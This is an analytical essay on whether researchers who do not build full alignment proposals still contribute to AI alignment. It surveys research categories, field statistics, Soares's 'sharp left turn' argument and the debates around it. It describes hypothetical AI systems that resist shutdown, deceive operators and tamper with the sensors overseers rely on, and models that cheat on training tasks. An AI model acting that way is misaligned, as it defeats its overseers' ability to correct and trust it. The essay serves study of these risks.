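# Whether researchers who do not work on full alignment proposals still contribute to AI alignment

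## What the question is and why researchers ask it

AI alignment is the research field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who made them. Few people in the field are designing a complete plan for this. Most study one training method, clarify one concept, build tools, or measure what existing models do, and some of them wonder whether this work contributes to alignment. If nobody has a plan that would make a very capable system safe, it is unclear whether improving one piece of an unknown plan is worth anything, and people who have spent years in the field disagree about it.

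### What a full alignment proposal has to contain

The problem is unusual because it concerns systems more capable than the people who made them. A company that wants a better-behaved chatbot can read its answers, mark the bad ones and train the model against them. That works as long as people can recognise a bad answer and the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Both conditions might fail with future systems. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the task as building and deploying AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. It cautions that today's methods may stop working as systems become more autonomous.

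A full alignment proposal is a complete plan for building a very capable AI system that is safe, with an explanation of why the plan would work. The explanation is the hard part. The proposal has to describe a way of training the system and name the property that is supposed to make it safe, such as sharing its users' goals or having no goals of its own. It then has to give reasons to expect that the training will produce this property rather than a convincing imitation of it, and that the property will last once people can no longer check the system's work unaided. A method that lacks these reasons may still be good, but nobody could rely on it to build a very capable system and know that the system was safe.

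Scientist AI is one candidate. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing it with funding from UK AISI. A "contextualization" system tracks where each piece of web text in the training data came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate fact from opinion and picks up fewer bad habits from human writing. One component of the model proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency, or tendency to pursue its own aims, as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone.

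UK AISI's short outline resembles a full proposal, with a training route, a safety property and some reasons. The reasons are the least developed part. The outline does not explain why a checker with little agency would stay that way as it became more capable, or why readable messages between the components would reveal all the reasoning that matters. UK AISI presents the project as groundwork.

Even proposals this complete are rare. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None". It estimates that between one and ten people work on Scientist AI.

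### Conceptual research, applied research and supporting work

The usual names for the smaller kinds of work come from *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021), a post by the researcher Adam Shimi on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. Conceptual research uses argument or mathematics to clarify the questions, concepts and possible failures of alignment. Applied research uses experiments on actual AI systems to test or develop alignment ideas.

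The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was among the first organisations to study alignment, is well known for its conceptual work on "highly reliable agent design". In a comment under adamShimi's post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that this work, the most abstract in the field, grew out of an attempt at a full proposal. MIRI's researchers had tried to sketch how to align an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. They immediately ran into puzzles about how an agent should reason about itself (self-reference) and about what would have happened had it acted differently (counterfactuals). They meant to resolve these quickly and return to the sketch. Researchers call this sort of work deconfusion, which means turning a muddled question into one that people can state and work on.

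Inoculation prompting is an applied project. Training sometimes rewards a model for mild misbehaviour, such as cheating on a coding task, and learning this can make the model more likely to misbehave in general. Researchers therefore instruct the model to misbehave in this mild way during training. The aim is for the model to learn to cheat when told to, and to be less likely to cheat without the instruction.

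Neither category has an obvious place for supporting work, meaning the engineering, evaluation, tools, data, training and organisation that help others do alignment research or act on it. An example is Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released as open source so that other researchers could use it to examine models.

The line between conceptual and applied work is blurry. Bensinger could not tell where MIRI's software experiments belonged, since they tested ideas far outside ordinary machine learning. He suggested two separate scales, one from familiar to novel AI designs and one from whiteboards to code. The researcher Steven Byrnes said more bluntly that conceptual work is openly about superintelligence, while applied work studies existing algorithms in the hope that the results will scale. adamShimi agreed with that description of the clusters but thought the difference in methods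 also mattered, and he insisted that he was classifying research, not people.

### Why each camp has felt left out

Shimi had a personal reason for drawing the distinction. He admitted that in several conversations he had said "real alignment research" when he meant conceptual research, and that he noticed only hours later, after calming down, that he did not believe the applied part was fake. He attributed the lapse to frustration and concluded that the two kinds of research succeed or fail together.

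Some years later, a user of another forum raised the same doubt by asking whether anyone there felt they had personally made a substantial contribution to AI safety, meaning technical progress that kept pace with progress in AI capability. The user complained that the most popular posts mostly restated the problem. One person answered with inoculation prompting, a method that nobody presents as a solution to the whole problem. In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, the organiser describes wanting participants who "actually sincerely tried to solve the hard part of alignment", which implies a low opinion of most work in the field. The programme went badly, largely because of what the organiser calls fixable mistakes, but it drew 298 applicants, about half of them with doctorates.

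This feeling is partly historical. According to adamShimi, MIRI was pretty much the whole field when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The most prominent people in alignment showed little interest in experiments, and he supposes that many applied researchers came to define themselves against MIRI. The style of the early work also put off people who might have done conceptual research. MIRI's work had left him and people he mentored believing that they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute. Bensinger said that the agent-design work had always been about deconfusion, not about solving all of philosophy, and conceded that MIRI had explained this badly.

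*What just happened?*, a critical retrospective by a former OpenAI researcher, dates the shift toward applied research to around the founding of OpenAI in 2015, and gives Paul Christiano much of the credit for the underlying arguments. Christiano proposed that researchers study "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI that developers reach by scaling up known techniques without any new insight into intelligence. If AGI came that way, experiments on neural networks would be experiments on an early version of it. By 2021, in adamShimi's view, applied research had dwarfed conceptual research in people, publications and prestige. He thought this was because applied work sits inside machine learning, produces experiments and uses skills that universities teach, and that merit had little to do with it. Conceptual research, by contrast, relied on newcomers who had taught themselves from forum posts.

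When Shimi proposed a journal for alignment research, Ryan Carey, another researcher, replied that the big machine-learning conferences were already opening up, with ten or so safety papers in the past year. Carey added that papers like "Logical Inductors" or "AI safety via debate" were still very hard to place. Shimi noticed that both of these exceptions were conceptual, so the progress Carey described had reached only the non-conceptual half of the field.

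Conceptual and applied researchers both still face criticism. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of expert interviews, the most common criticisms included an over-reliance on theoretical argument, which is aimed at conceptual researchers, and support for the leading AI companies, which is aimed mostly at applied ones. The interviewer warned that the sample was not necessarily representative. A newer, more optimistic reason for doubt appears in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, which quotes Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, arguing that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve. If he is right, theorists who want an answer before the first very capable system arrives have the most reason to question their own work.

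### How the field divides today

Arb Research defines AI safety as any technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects. Its 2025 review covers the year to the end of November and sorts the work into roughly 70 research agendas. The totals below add up its entries by section. Some papers appear under more than one agenda, so the totals are a better guide to proportions than to absolute size.

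| Section of the review | What the work does | Agendas | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | Shapes or restrains model behaviour, mostly without looking inside | 25 | 222 |
| White-box safety | Studies models' internal workings | 14 | 202 |
| Evaluations | Measures capabilities and tendencies, or attacks models to find flaws | 12 | 183 |
| Theory | Develops concepts and proofs | 9 | 65 |
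| Multi-agent work | Aligns groups of AI systems, or AI with groups of people | 6 | 62 |
| "Make AI solve it" | Uses AI systems to supervise or explain others | 5 | 25 |
| Safety by construction | Designs systems meant to be safe from the start | 3 | 13 |

Theory accounts for about 8% of the outputs. Safety by construction, which includes Scientist AI and would include most of the work closest to a full proposal, accounts for under 2%. The review estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on the ordinary task of adjusting models by training on their outputs, while no theory agenda with a staffing estimate has more than ten people.

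These numbers probably understate conceptual work. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, left out private documents, and concedes that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". It also used language models to help process the links, and a commenter from AE Studio, an alignment research company, pointed out that the three papers listed for the company had invented titles, although the links led to real work. These flaws are far too small to reverse a gap of several hundred outputs.

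Estimates of the field's size depend on which work is counted. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents, up from 300 in 2022, and non-technical work at about 500, up from 100. Yet Arb Research's figure for routine model training alone is nearly as large as that technical total. The most likely explanation is that the two counts differ on whether engineers who make commercial models follow instructions are doing alignment research. Arb Research puts growth at around 20% a year, roughly in line with the technical count, which doubled in three years, or grew about 26% a year.

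Many kinds of partial work receive funding. The Alignment Project, a grant programme that UK AISI launched in July 2025, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Total funding is £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Shortlisted applicants had to sharpen their theory of change, which states the steps leading from their work to the outcome it is meant to improve, but they did not need a plan for the whole problem. Of the three grants UK AISI highlighted to show the portfolio's range, only Scientist AI resembles a full proposal. One of the others applies the economics of incentives to AI systems, and the other tests a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict.

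The most direct evidence of what alignment researchers think of the field's prospects is a survey that is now old. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) questioned about 125 alignment researchers for AE Studio, nearly all recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong. About 40% had been in the field for two years or more, and 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Respondents generally did not believe that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived (the most common answer was "somewhat disagree") or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. They rated evaluations and interpretability (the study of models' internal workings) as most promising and theory as least promising.

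The fuller write-up, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, reports that over 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development and over 55% wanted a more multidisciplinary field. Respondents were also more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. So a researcher can doubt that the field will solve alignment in time and still expect the work to make progress. In free-text answers, some worried that the field had no objective measure of research impact and no clear standard for who counts as an alignment researcher. AE Studio pursues neglected approaches itself and read the results as support for doing so. The respondents were also volunteers from one forum, so they may not represent researchers at large companies or universities.

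Later surveys do not replace it. *Expert Survey* asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 research areas. They rated early warning and monitoring favorably, but rating each area does not show whether the areas together will suffice. *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* drew on a panel of 14 people, most of whom focus on s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale).

### Three meanings of "contributing"

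When researchers ask whether they are contributing to alignment, they may be asking whether their work belongs to the field, whether it makes a safe outcome more likely, or whether it is the best use of their time. The first question depends on how the field is defined, the second on the work's actual effects, and the third on the researcher and what else they could be doing. Showing that a method would not align an arbitrarily capable system does not settle any of these questions.

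WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let language models browse the internet, shows how widely the answers can differ. *What just happened?* reports that in 2021 John Schulman, who worked on the project, argued that it was alignment research, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. His argument persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join. WebGPT belonged to the field by its stated aim and by the motives of many of the people working on it.

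WebGPT's effect on safety is much less clear. ChatGPT seems to have inherited a good deal of WebGPT's code, and its launch drew many billions of dollars into building more capable AI. Christiano has defended a closely related line of work, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. He argues that ChatGPT would have had much the same impact without it. *What just happened?* responds by citing OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred a small model trained on feedback to one more than a hundred times larger trained only on example answers. This is good evidence that the technique made models more pleasant to use, but weaker evidence about how the launch would have gone without it. The account of WebGPT also rests partly on the memory of one participant who has since turned against the whole approach.

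If WebGPT did no harm because another team would soon have built the same thing, then any good it did would also have happened without the researchers. That makes the project look like a worse use of their time.

Work outside the field can also contribute to a safe outcome. Arb Research leaves policy, misuse and highly secure data centres out of its review, while calling such work relevant to the overall risk. By that definition, an engineer who protects a powerful model from theft is outside the field, but may still do more for a safe outcome than many people inside it. The best use of someone's time depends on their alternatives. Two of the Alignment Project's grantees, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, are economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour. Whether they should spend a year on AI depends on what economists with their training would otherwise do with that year,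 and they probably wouldn't spend it on a full alignment proposal.

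## The view that only work on the hard part counts

Some researchers think that most alignment work misses the one obstacle that matters. They call it the hard part, meaning whatever would still defeat us if we had removed every easier obstacle. On this view, a method that makes today's models more honest may work well and still count for almost nothing, because the hard part would undo its benefits. For a piece of work to count, its success would have to remove some of the hard part, but the work need not be a full alignment proposal. These researchers think very little current work meets this standard.

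The best-known version of this view comes from Nate Soares of MIRI, who set it out in two posts in 2022. He thinks the hard part is more technical than moral, because aiming an AGI at any goal at all is harder than choosing a good one. He considers alignment a normal scientific problem of a kind that people have solved many times, and he dislikes the common misconception that he thinks it is extraordinarily difficult. He is pessimistic because almost nobody is working on the hard parts.

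### The sharp left turn

Soares thinks the central difficulty is that a system's capabilities generalise better than its alignment, meaning that the capabilities keep working in situations less like those in training. He expects this difference to appear at a particular point, which he calls the sharp left turn.

His account begins with a jump in capability. A team trains an AI system that becomes good at physics, bioengineering and psychology, and capable enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. The system probably gets no specific training for its most impressive feats. He gives humans as a precedent, since they landed on the moon using a general intelligence that had evolved for other reasons, without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

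The system's good behaviour fails to keep up with its abilities. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who passed on the most genes, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which usually led to that result. When people came to understand genetic fitness, they kept these desires and invented condoms instead of trying to maximise their fitness. Similarly, a system that obeys in training may have learned habits that only look like obedience there, and these may stop producing obedient behaviour once the system can do much more.

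Soares's explanation for the difference is that accurate thinking works in much the same way everywhere, so many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to reason and plan. The goal that this reasoning serves is, in his words, a "free parameter", and no similar pressure moves it toward what the developers want. Better planning also works against the developers' safeguards, because a system can pursue almost any goal more successfully if nobody switches it off.

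He illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains its systems in many video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. They let designated characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as any others. The company decides that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the turn. The training that stopped it from convincing itself that bad situations were unlikely still works, because it was training in accuracy. But the training to accept shutdown stops working, and the system starts to resist shutdown and to deceive its operators where that helps.

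Soares thinks self-improvement could cause the turn, but the turn doesn't require a system to rewrite its own code. Humans outstripped every other animal without being able to redesign their brains. The danger of the turn depends largely on whether failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, claims in *AGI Ruin* (2022). If he is wrong, developers could study a system that had taken the turn and try again, and gradual work on existing methods would be worth much more.

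### Which plans would survive the turn

In July 2022 Soares applied this idea to more than a dozen research plans. He asked of each whether, if it worked, it would keep a system aligned through the turn or make it aligned afterwards. Most of his post consists of invented conversations with the researchers. He showed them few of these conversations, and he warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of their proposals in important ways.

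Truthful AI, which Owen Cotton-Barratt and others had written about, fails the test. If an AGI were reliably truthful, people could ask it whether it was planning to deceive them. Soares agrees that this would be nice, but asks how anyone would make the system truthful and keep it truthful after the turn. He compares this with building an AGI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice, but nobody knows how to build a system that would still pursue it after the turn. Truth is a much harder target, because defining it requires saying what the operators believe and which ways of translating an unfamiliar idea for them count as manipulation. Anyone who could aim an AGI at truth would already know how to aim one at diamond, and the proposal contains no method for either.

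In the comments on Soares's post, Cotton-Barratt replied that he and his co-authors had not been trying to solve the hard part. He hoped that truthful AI would leave society better placed to deal with alignment, and that the subject would attract talented people whose discoveries might carry over to alignment. He wrote that Soares could berate him for choosing a different problem but not for missing the point. Truthful AI still fails the test, but his reply shows that work can fail it and still help in ways the test was not meant to measure.

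Soares is more favourable to interpretability. He thinks it would solve the hard part only if the tools still worked on difficult concepts inside an AGI after the turn, the AGI's design happened to let people aim it at a concept of their choice, and the tools gave them enough understanding to do so. He is sceptical of all three conditions. He still wants more people to work on interpretability, because he expects it to strengthen whatever other plan deals with the hard part. He would also count a programme to understand and reshape the first AGI as a real attempt on the problem, but he thinks current researchers are aiming much lower. Part of him also fears that developers will use their results to build more capable systems first.

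Soares thinks the researcher John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions does aim at the problem. Wentworth suspects that very different minds arrive at many of the same concepts because of how the world is structured, and that mathematics could describe the format those concepts share. Researchers who understood this format might be able to find a concept such as diamond inside an AGI even after the system had revised its whole picture of the world, which would give them something to aim the AGI at. Soares doubts the main hypothesis and does not expect the research to succeed, but he counts it because success would remove a large part of the obstacle. He does not count Eric Drexler's plan to rely on many separate AI services, none of them an AGI, because it tries to avoid the obstacle. Soares therefore judges a project by what it aims at, so work that is unlikely to succeed or covers only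 part of the problem can count, while a reliable and useful method aimed at something else does not.

Soares counts about three approaches that attack some of the hard part, all supported by MIRI, and one or two others that might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. Roughly two more could provide small safety gains. Nine or more either assume the problem away or hope to avoid it. The count looks suspicious because Soares is a MIRI researcher, but he attributes the result to MIRI funding, or offering to fund, nearly everyone whose work he thinks would help. He also criticizes the pace of that work, estimating that it would take a century at the past decade's rate.

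Soares stops short of claiming that only work on the hard part counts. He calls solving this part necessary but not sufficient, and says there is "dignity" in attacking other real problems. He praises the people whose plans he rejects, and does not blame someone who works on the wrong problem more than someone who works on none. He objects to how effort is distributed, which he compares to having many contingency plans and nobody working on Plan A. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated attacks on the hard part, he would start to think the odds might be favourable, even if he doubted each attack. His objection is a good reason to move some people toward the hard part, provided he is right about what it is.

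### Christiano's reply

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) was one of the plans that failed. It was the main project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded. A capable model may know things it does not report, including that something has gone wrong, and ELK is the problem of training a "reporter" that reveals what the model knows. Soares objected that after the turn a model might gain abilities by some route other than gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which developers train neural networks, and that its concepts might become unreadable to the reporter. He imagined scientists who scan mammals' brains throughout evolution and have more or less decoded the visual cortex when one species suddenly starts doing topology.

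Christiano replied in a comment that Soares had not described anything specific enough to work on. He wrote that talk of a "capabilities well" would not help until someone explained what it looked like, why it raised different problems from gradient descent and why particular methods would fail there. ARC's practice was to write down ways capabilities might generalise far beyond training, such as a causal model of the world that holds everywhere or trial-and-error learning after deployment, then check whether a proposed method would generalise along with them and add any gap to its list of problems. Christiano had also thought about abilities that come from outside gradient descent, which a model might gain by searching internally for good strategies, reasoning about how to think better or inventing new algorithms. He considered some of these real problems but saw none that looked fatal.

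Each side thinks the other is being vague. One commenter suggested that Christiano wanted concrete problems while MIRI wanted concrete solutions. Christiano disagreed, saying he thought MIRI was vague about both and would call him concrete only about the parts that did not matter. Wentworth objected that stating the problem faithfully might be the hard part, in which case people who work only on what they can already state may never reach it. Christiano replied that he would take a general pattern seriously if it came from many failed proposals, but that nobody had derived the sharp left turn that way. He said existing methods broke down earlier, for reasons people could describe.

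Christiano's view is the better guide to what to do next, because researchers cannot tell whether they are making progress on a difficulty if nobody can give an example of it. But his method only finds failures that somebody has imagined, and Soares is worried about a system that thinks of things its designers did not. Christiano wants researchers to work on the hardest difficulty they can state concretely, even if solving it would leave the rest of the problem unsolved, so he is not defending work on easy problems.

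### Evidence since 2022

Soares admitted that his theory is inconvenient to test. He expects systems to keep improving on measures of alignment before the turn, so improvement should not reassure anyone, and he thinks people already have most of the advance warning they will get. He said he might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined the theory, or if systems reached certain levels of capability without a turn, although he could not say beforehand which levels.

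Models have improved, as he predicted and his critics would have too. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that, on several measures, models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues, more optimistically, that models which cheat on a task will admit it if asked, and will call it wrong. It says the biggest objection is that these systems are not yet smart enough to take over, which is roughly what Soares would say.

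OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes experiments that gave models extra documents about aligned or misaligned AI partway through training. The documents influenced behaviour in situations close to the training material, but the influence faded in less similar ones. In ordinary chat, models given either kind of document were similarly aligned, and more aligned than models given none. When the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks themselves, the documents made no detectable difference. More reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, had a larger effect in every unfamiliar setting. These results fit the claim that alignment generalises poorly, but they are early, concern one method, and involve no sudden jump in capability.

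Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* finds serious misbehaviour in current models and reports that inoculation prompting and similar techniques do not fix it in practice. The author mostly blames poor incentives in training, where developers grade tasks that are hard to check, and does not think the models have coherent goals. The problem would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it, but developers can study it now, which makes it more like the concrete difficulties on Christiano's list than a sharp left turn.

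Steven Byrnes reviewed the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He lists replies to Soares, including one by Quintin Pope, who argues that evolution provides no evidence for the turn. Natural selection shaped how people learn, and people then acquired their goals by learning, so the way a person's values form may be a better guide to AI training than the way evolution formed the species. Byrnes presents both the case that capabilities generalise further than alignment and the opposite case, and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems. He is mostly pessimistic.

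A commenter argued that capabilities will probably grow smoothly, so developers can learn from each generation of models and correct what they missed. Byrnes admitted he was being uncharitable when he rephrased this as saying that there had been no turn yet, so there never would be. His warning is fair, but each more capable generation that arrives without a turn is still some evidence against one, unless there is a theoretical reason to expect it only later.

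Richard Ngo, whose views Soares had caricatured in one of the invented conversations, put the chance that Soares was right at about 20%. Ngo had himself recently criticized research directions that would not solve a hard version of the problem. A 20% chance would justify much more work on the turn than Soares found in 2022, but not dismissing all other work, since there would be an 80% chance that the main danger lay elsewhere or that easier methods could handle it.

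### Streetlighting

Wentworth tried to explain in December 2024 why so few people work on the hard part. His post, *The Field of AI Alignment*, opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Streetlighting in research means working on a problem because it is tractable, even though the answer lies elsewhere. Wentworth had hoped alignment researchers would settle on a shared way of working and start to progress faster, but he now thinks streetlighting has become dominant instead.

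He blames selection first. Two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant. Alice works on ELK, learns why it is so hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He gets small but tangible results, feels that he is making progress and keeps his funding. His results are easy to see, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work improves humanity's chances. If this happens across the field, most of the people left in it will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

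Wentworth thinks companies make a similar selection. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. One prominent thinker says that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another holds a view that might permit racing if interpreted loosely. The executive adopts the more permissive view, and an even more permissive version spreads through the company.

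The other part of Wentworth's explanation is that researchers flinch away from the hard problem. Carol, another newcomer, starts to study ELK and notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In the worst cases people would see nothing wrong, so they could neither fix the problem nor train against it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve this without relying on accurate sensors, which Wentworth considers the real core of ELK. She sees no way to start, and within seconds she turns back to something easier. Later she may justify this by saying that work on the easier version is useful marginal progress, or that it will help align near-term systems, which can then solve the harder problems. Most often she does not think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

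Carol's justifications are also serious arguments about how research makes progress, and many people hold them for other reasons. An argument isn't false just because someone adopted it to avoid a hard problem. Wentworth adds that a person who loses one of these justifications will promptly find another. That is probably true of some people, but it lets him treat any defence of partial work as a symptom of the flinch, so we can't use the flinch to tell which defences are wrong.

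His remedy is to recruit different people. He thinks making progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, though not necessarily a PhD, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He says physicists who understand these problems tend to see ways to start on them immediately, while the student clubs of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, mostly bring in undergraduates who do not. He has tried training people and found no substitute for years of technical study. He also wants the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

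Wentworth's evidence for all this is his own experience, including a theory conference where he thought many of the participants were making progress. But Bob also saw footholds and felt he was making progress. Under Wentworth's selection model that feeling is unreliable, so the physicists need the same outside check as Bob.

Wentworth assumes, rather than argues, that the field is streetlighting, because answering every researcher's reasons for their work would fill hundreds of pages. He links to other posts instead. He also grants that, under the selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones, since a field that had chosen its tractable problems wisely would also have many researchers like Bob.

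### Telling streetlighting from a sensible choice

The popularity of easy problems therefore doesn't show whether researchers are streetlighting. How they respond to disappointing results would be better evidence. Researchers who chose a tractable problem for good reasons should be able to say beforehand how a result would bear on a harder one, and should change course if it turns out not to, whereas those who are streetlighting will tend to keep the project and find a new reason for it. One could compare what teams wrote in their grant applications with what they did after a negative result. The OpenAI experiment is a small example of the better response, since the researchers tested their method under conditions far from those in which it worked and published the failure.

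Funders could also test the selection model more directly by supporting some people like Alice for several years without asking for early results. Bob's choice would look more sensible if they produced nothing that others could use, while important results would mean that short grants had been driving out valuable work. The test would be slow and expensive, and somebody would still have to judge which results were important.

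The joke also assumes that everyone knows the keys are in the park. In alignment, even the critics disagree about where to look. Soares puts ELK among the plans that assume the hard part away or hope to avoid it, while Wentworth uses it as his example of a hard problem that people abandon. Wentworth made a similar complaint in 2022 about researchers who look for "Clever Ways To Avoid Doing Hard Things". A commenter on *Principles for alignment agency projects* replied that helping people around the world write better reward functions, the formal objectives they give AI systems, was also hard. Accusing someone of streetlighting requires a fairly reliable idea of where the answer is, and the dispute between Soares and Christiano suggests that nobody has one yet. Until someone does, it is reasonable for some researchers to work on the more tractable problems.

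### What counts as alignment research

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on the hard part, defines the field more narrowly. He writes in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), a guide for newcomers, that "most people don't do real alignment research." A reader responded with a list of recent findings, including the effect that inoculation prompting relies on. Benson-Tilsen replied that it barely makes sense to call such work alignment research, though some of it seemed to him like good research.

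He compared the task to reaching the moon starting from the technology of ancient Greece. In his analogy, most of the leading work is like making nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability work is like learning to grind stone. That might lead to telescopes, which would still be irrelevant, and eventually to camera lenses, which would help a little. Some attempts to steer a model by altering its internal activity are like mixing substances at random, which will not work but might produce an explosive and, much later, a rocket propellant. Most work on the theory of agents is like mathematicians playing around, which leads toward calculus but takes a very long time. He says there is also a better approach that no one, including him, has found.

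Almost everything in this analogy except the sketches helps eventually. The complaint is that it helps too slowly, and how strong that complaint is depends on how much time is left and on whether a faster approach exists, which Benson-Tilsen admits is a guess. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* uses the same comparison to make a different point, that Newton's mechanics would be very useful to someone planning the first trip to the moon, but the trip would also depend on solving many other problems.

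Another commenter gave a better reason for the narrow boundary. Researchers at Anthropic can demonstrate that a problem exists, observe how current models behave and make conjectures about later ones, but they have no theory that would make anyone extremely confident that a technique will work on later models. A full alignment proposal would need such a theory. But experiments can help people find one, or show that a proposed one is wrong, so the lack of a theory is a poor reason to exclude experiments from the field.

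Benson-Tilsen also sees great value in some of the work he excludes. He says research that makes AI risks easier for others to see is arguably much more important at the margin than actual alignment research, because it helps slow down work on more capable systems. He would rather see AGI research stopped than see more people take up his own problem, and he considers raising human intelligence a better investment. For a researcher deciding what to do, the work's effect on safety matters more than whether it counts as alignment research.

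### Product safety and the "projection problem"

A 2026 forum post argues that the label matters a good deal when it attracts money. The post describes a "projection problem", in which researchers begin with the dangers of superintelligent AI, turn them into experiments on current models and end up studying something else. They may put a model in a scenario with conflicting objectives, watch it reason toward an alarming choice and report a sign of scheming. In the post's view, that choice is a failure to train the model properly. Or they may evaluate, attack and monitor current models, which is what a company's own safety team does before releasing a product.

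The author considers product safety important but not neglected, since companies have a commercial reason to pay for it. The author objects to charitable funders supporting it as if it addressed existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. Donors who paid to make today's self-driving cars safer would mainly speed up their adoption. Similarly, safer chatbots may attract more customers and so help fund the more capable systems that the donors were worried about.

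The criticism of the experiments gets weaker as models become better at carrying out long plans by themselves, because a model that acts on an alarming choice can do damage whether or not it has goals of its own. The argument about funding does not depend on this, but it assumes that companies will pay for most of the useful work on current models. They will probably pay to fix faults that customers notice, but they have much less reason to publish a test that embarrasses them or to study a fault that will become serious only in systems they have not built yet. A donor could sensibly pay for either kind of work.

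## The view that partial methods and supporting work count

Many researchers who work on partial methods agree with critics that these methods would fail on a sufficiently capable system, but think the work is worth doing anyway. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, listed the reasons in a draft that he later posted on a forum. He warned that friends who had read it raised many issues he had not addressed.

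Shlegeris thinks that aligning superintelligent systems involves problems that no technique proposed so far can fix. Even if engineers overcame every practical difficulty and applied all the known techniques together, he would not be confident of getting a safe system that could compete with an unsafe one. Success would require luck in how such systems happen to work, and nobody could check that without training one.

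One of his examples is amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by dividing it among AI assistants, and developers train the next model on the combined answer. The hope is to avoid searching through ways of thinking that people can't interpret. But an unaligned rival can search anywhere, and it will probably find ways of thinking that the restricted system can't match. His other example is transparency. The best imaginable tool would explain everything a network does as well as a human could understand it, and would show what to change. If the network relies on concepts too complicated or alien for any human, even this tool falls short, and a system restricted to concepts people understand would be much weaker. One commenter was more worried about concepts that people could understand in principle but lack the tools to find.

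To be competitive, an aligned system has to keep up with what Shlegeris, in *The theory-practice gap*, calls the "unaligned benchmark", which is roughly what developers get by simply training a system on the task. Another commenter on the draft suggested thinking in terms of the alignment tax, or what developers give up by insisting on safety. At 0% they give up nothing, and at 100% people know how to build an unsafe AGI but not a safe one. The commenter no longer hoped for 0%, since keeping people involved in decisions is slow and expensive, and asked whether Shlegeris would call a method insufficient if its tax were only 1%.

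If a safe method has only a small alignment tax, governments could compensate by banning or taxing the unsafe alternative, as someone else in the discussion proposed. That would not help if the safe method stopped working altogether above some level of capability. Most of Shlegeris's examples are of this more serious kind, so his reasons for continuing to work on these methods have to hold even if the methods eventually fail.

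### Reasons to work on methods that will eventually fail

People may only need to align systems slightly more capable than themselves, rather than arbitrarily powerful ones, because those systems could then take over the remaining alignment research. Alternatively, narrow AI, meaning systems that are very good at particular jobs, may transform the world before general AI does. Such systems would not try to seize power, but aligning them would let people use them for more things and would probably make the transformation less frightening. Shlegeris points out that this argument is quite different from the traditional case for alignment research.

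The main objection is that a system able to do useful research may already have the properties that make alignment hard. One researcher used to expect safe help from language models because current ones seemed to him useful without having any goals that could be misaligned. He later decided that a system can be superhumanly useful only if it chooses actions for their consequences, since otherwise it could not get around new obstacles. If he is right, developers need most of the solution before they can hand any research off to AI. This objection does not apply to the argument about narrow AI, but that argument also offers less, because critics such as Soares never feared narrow systems.

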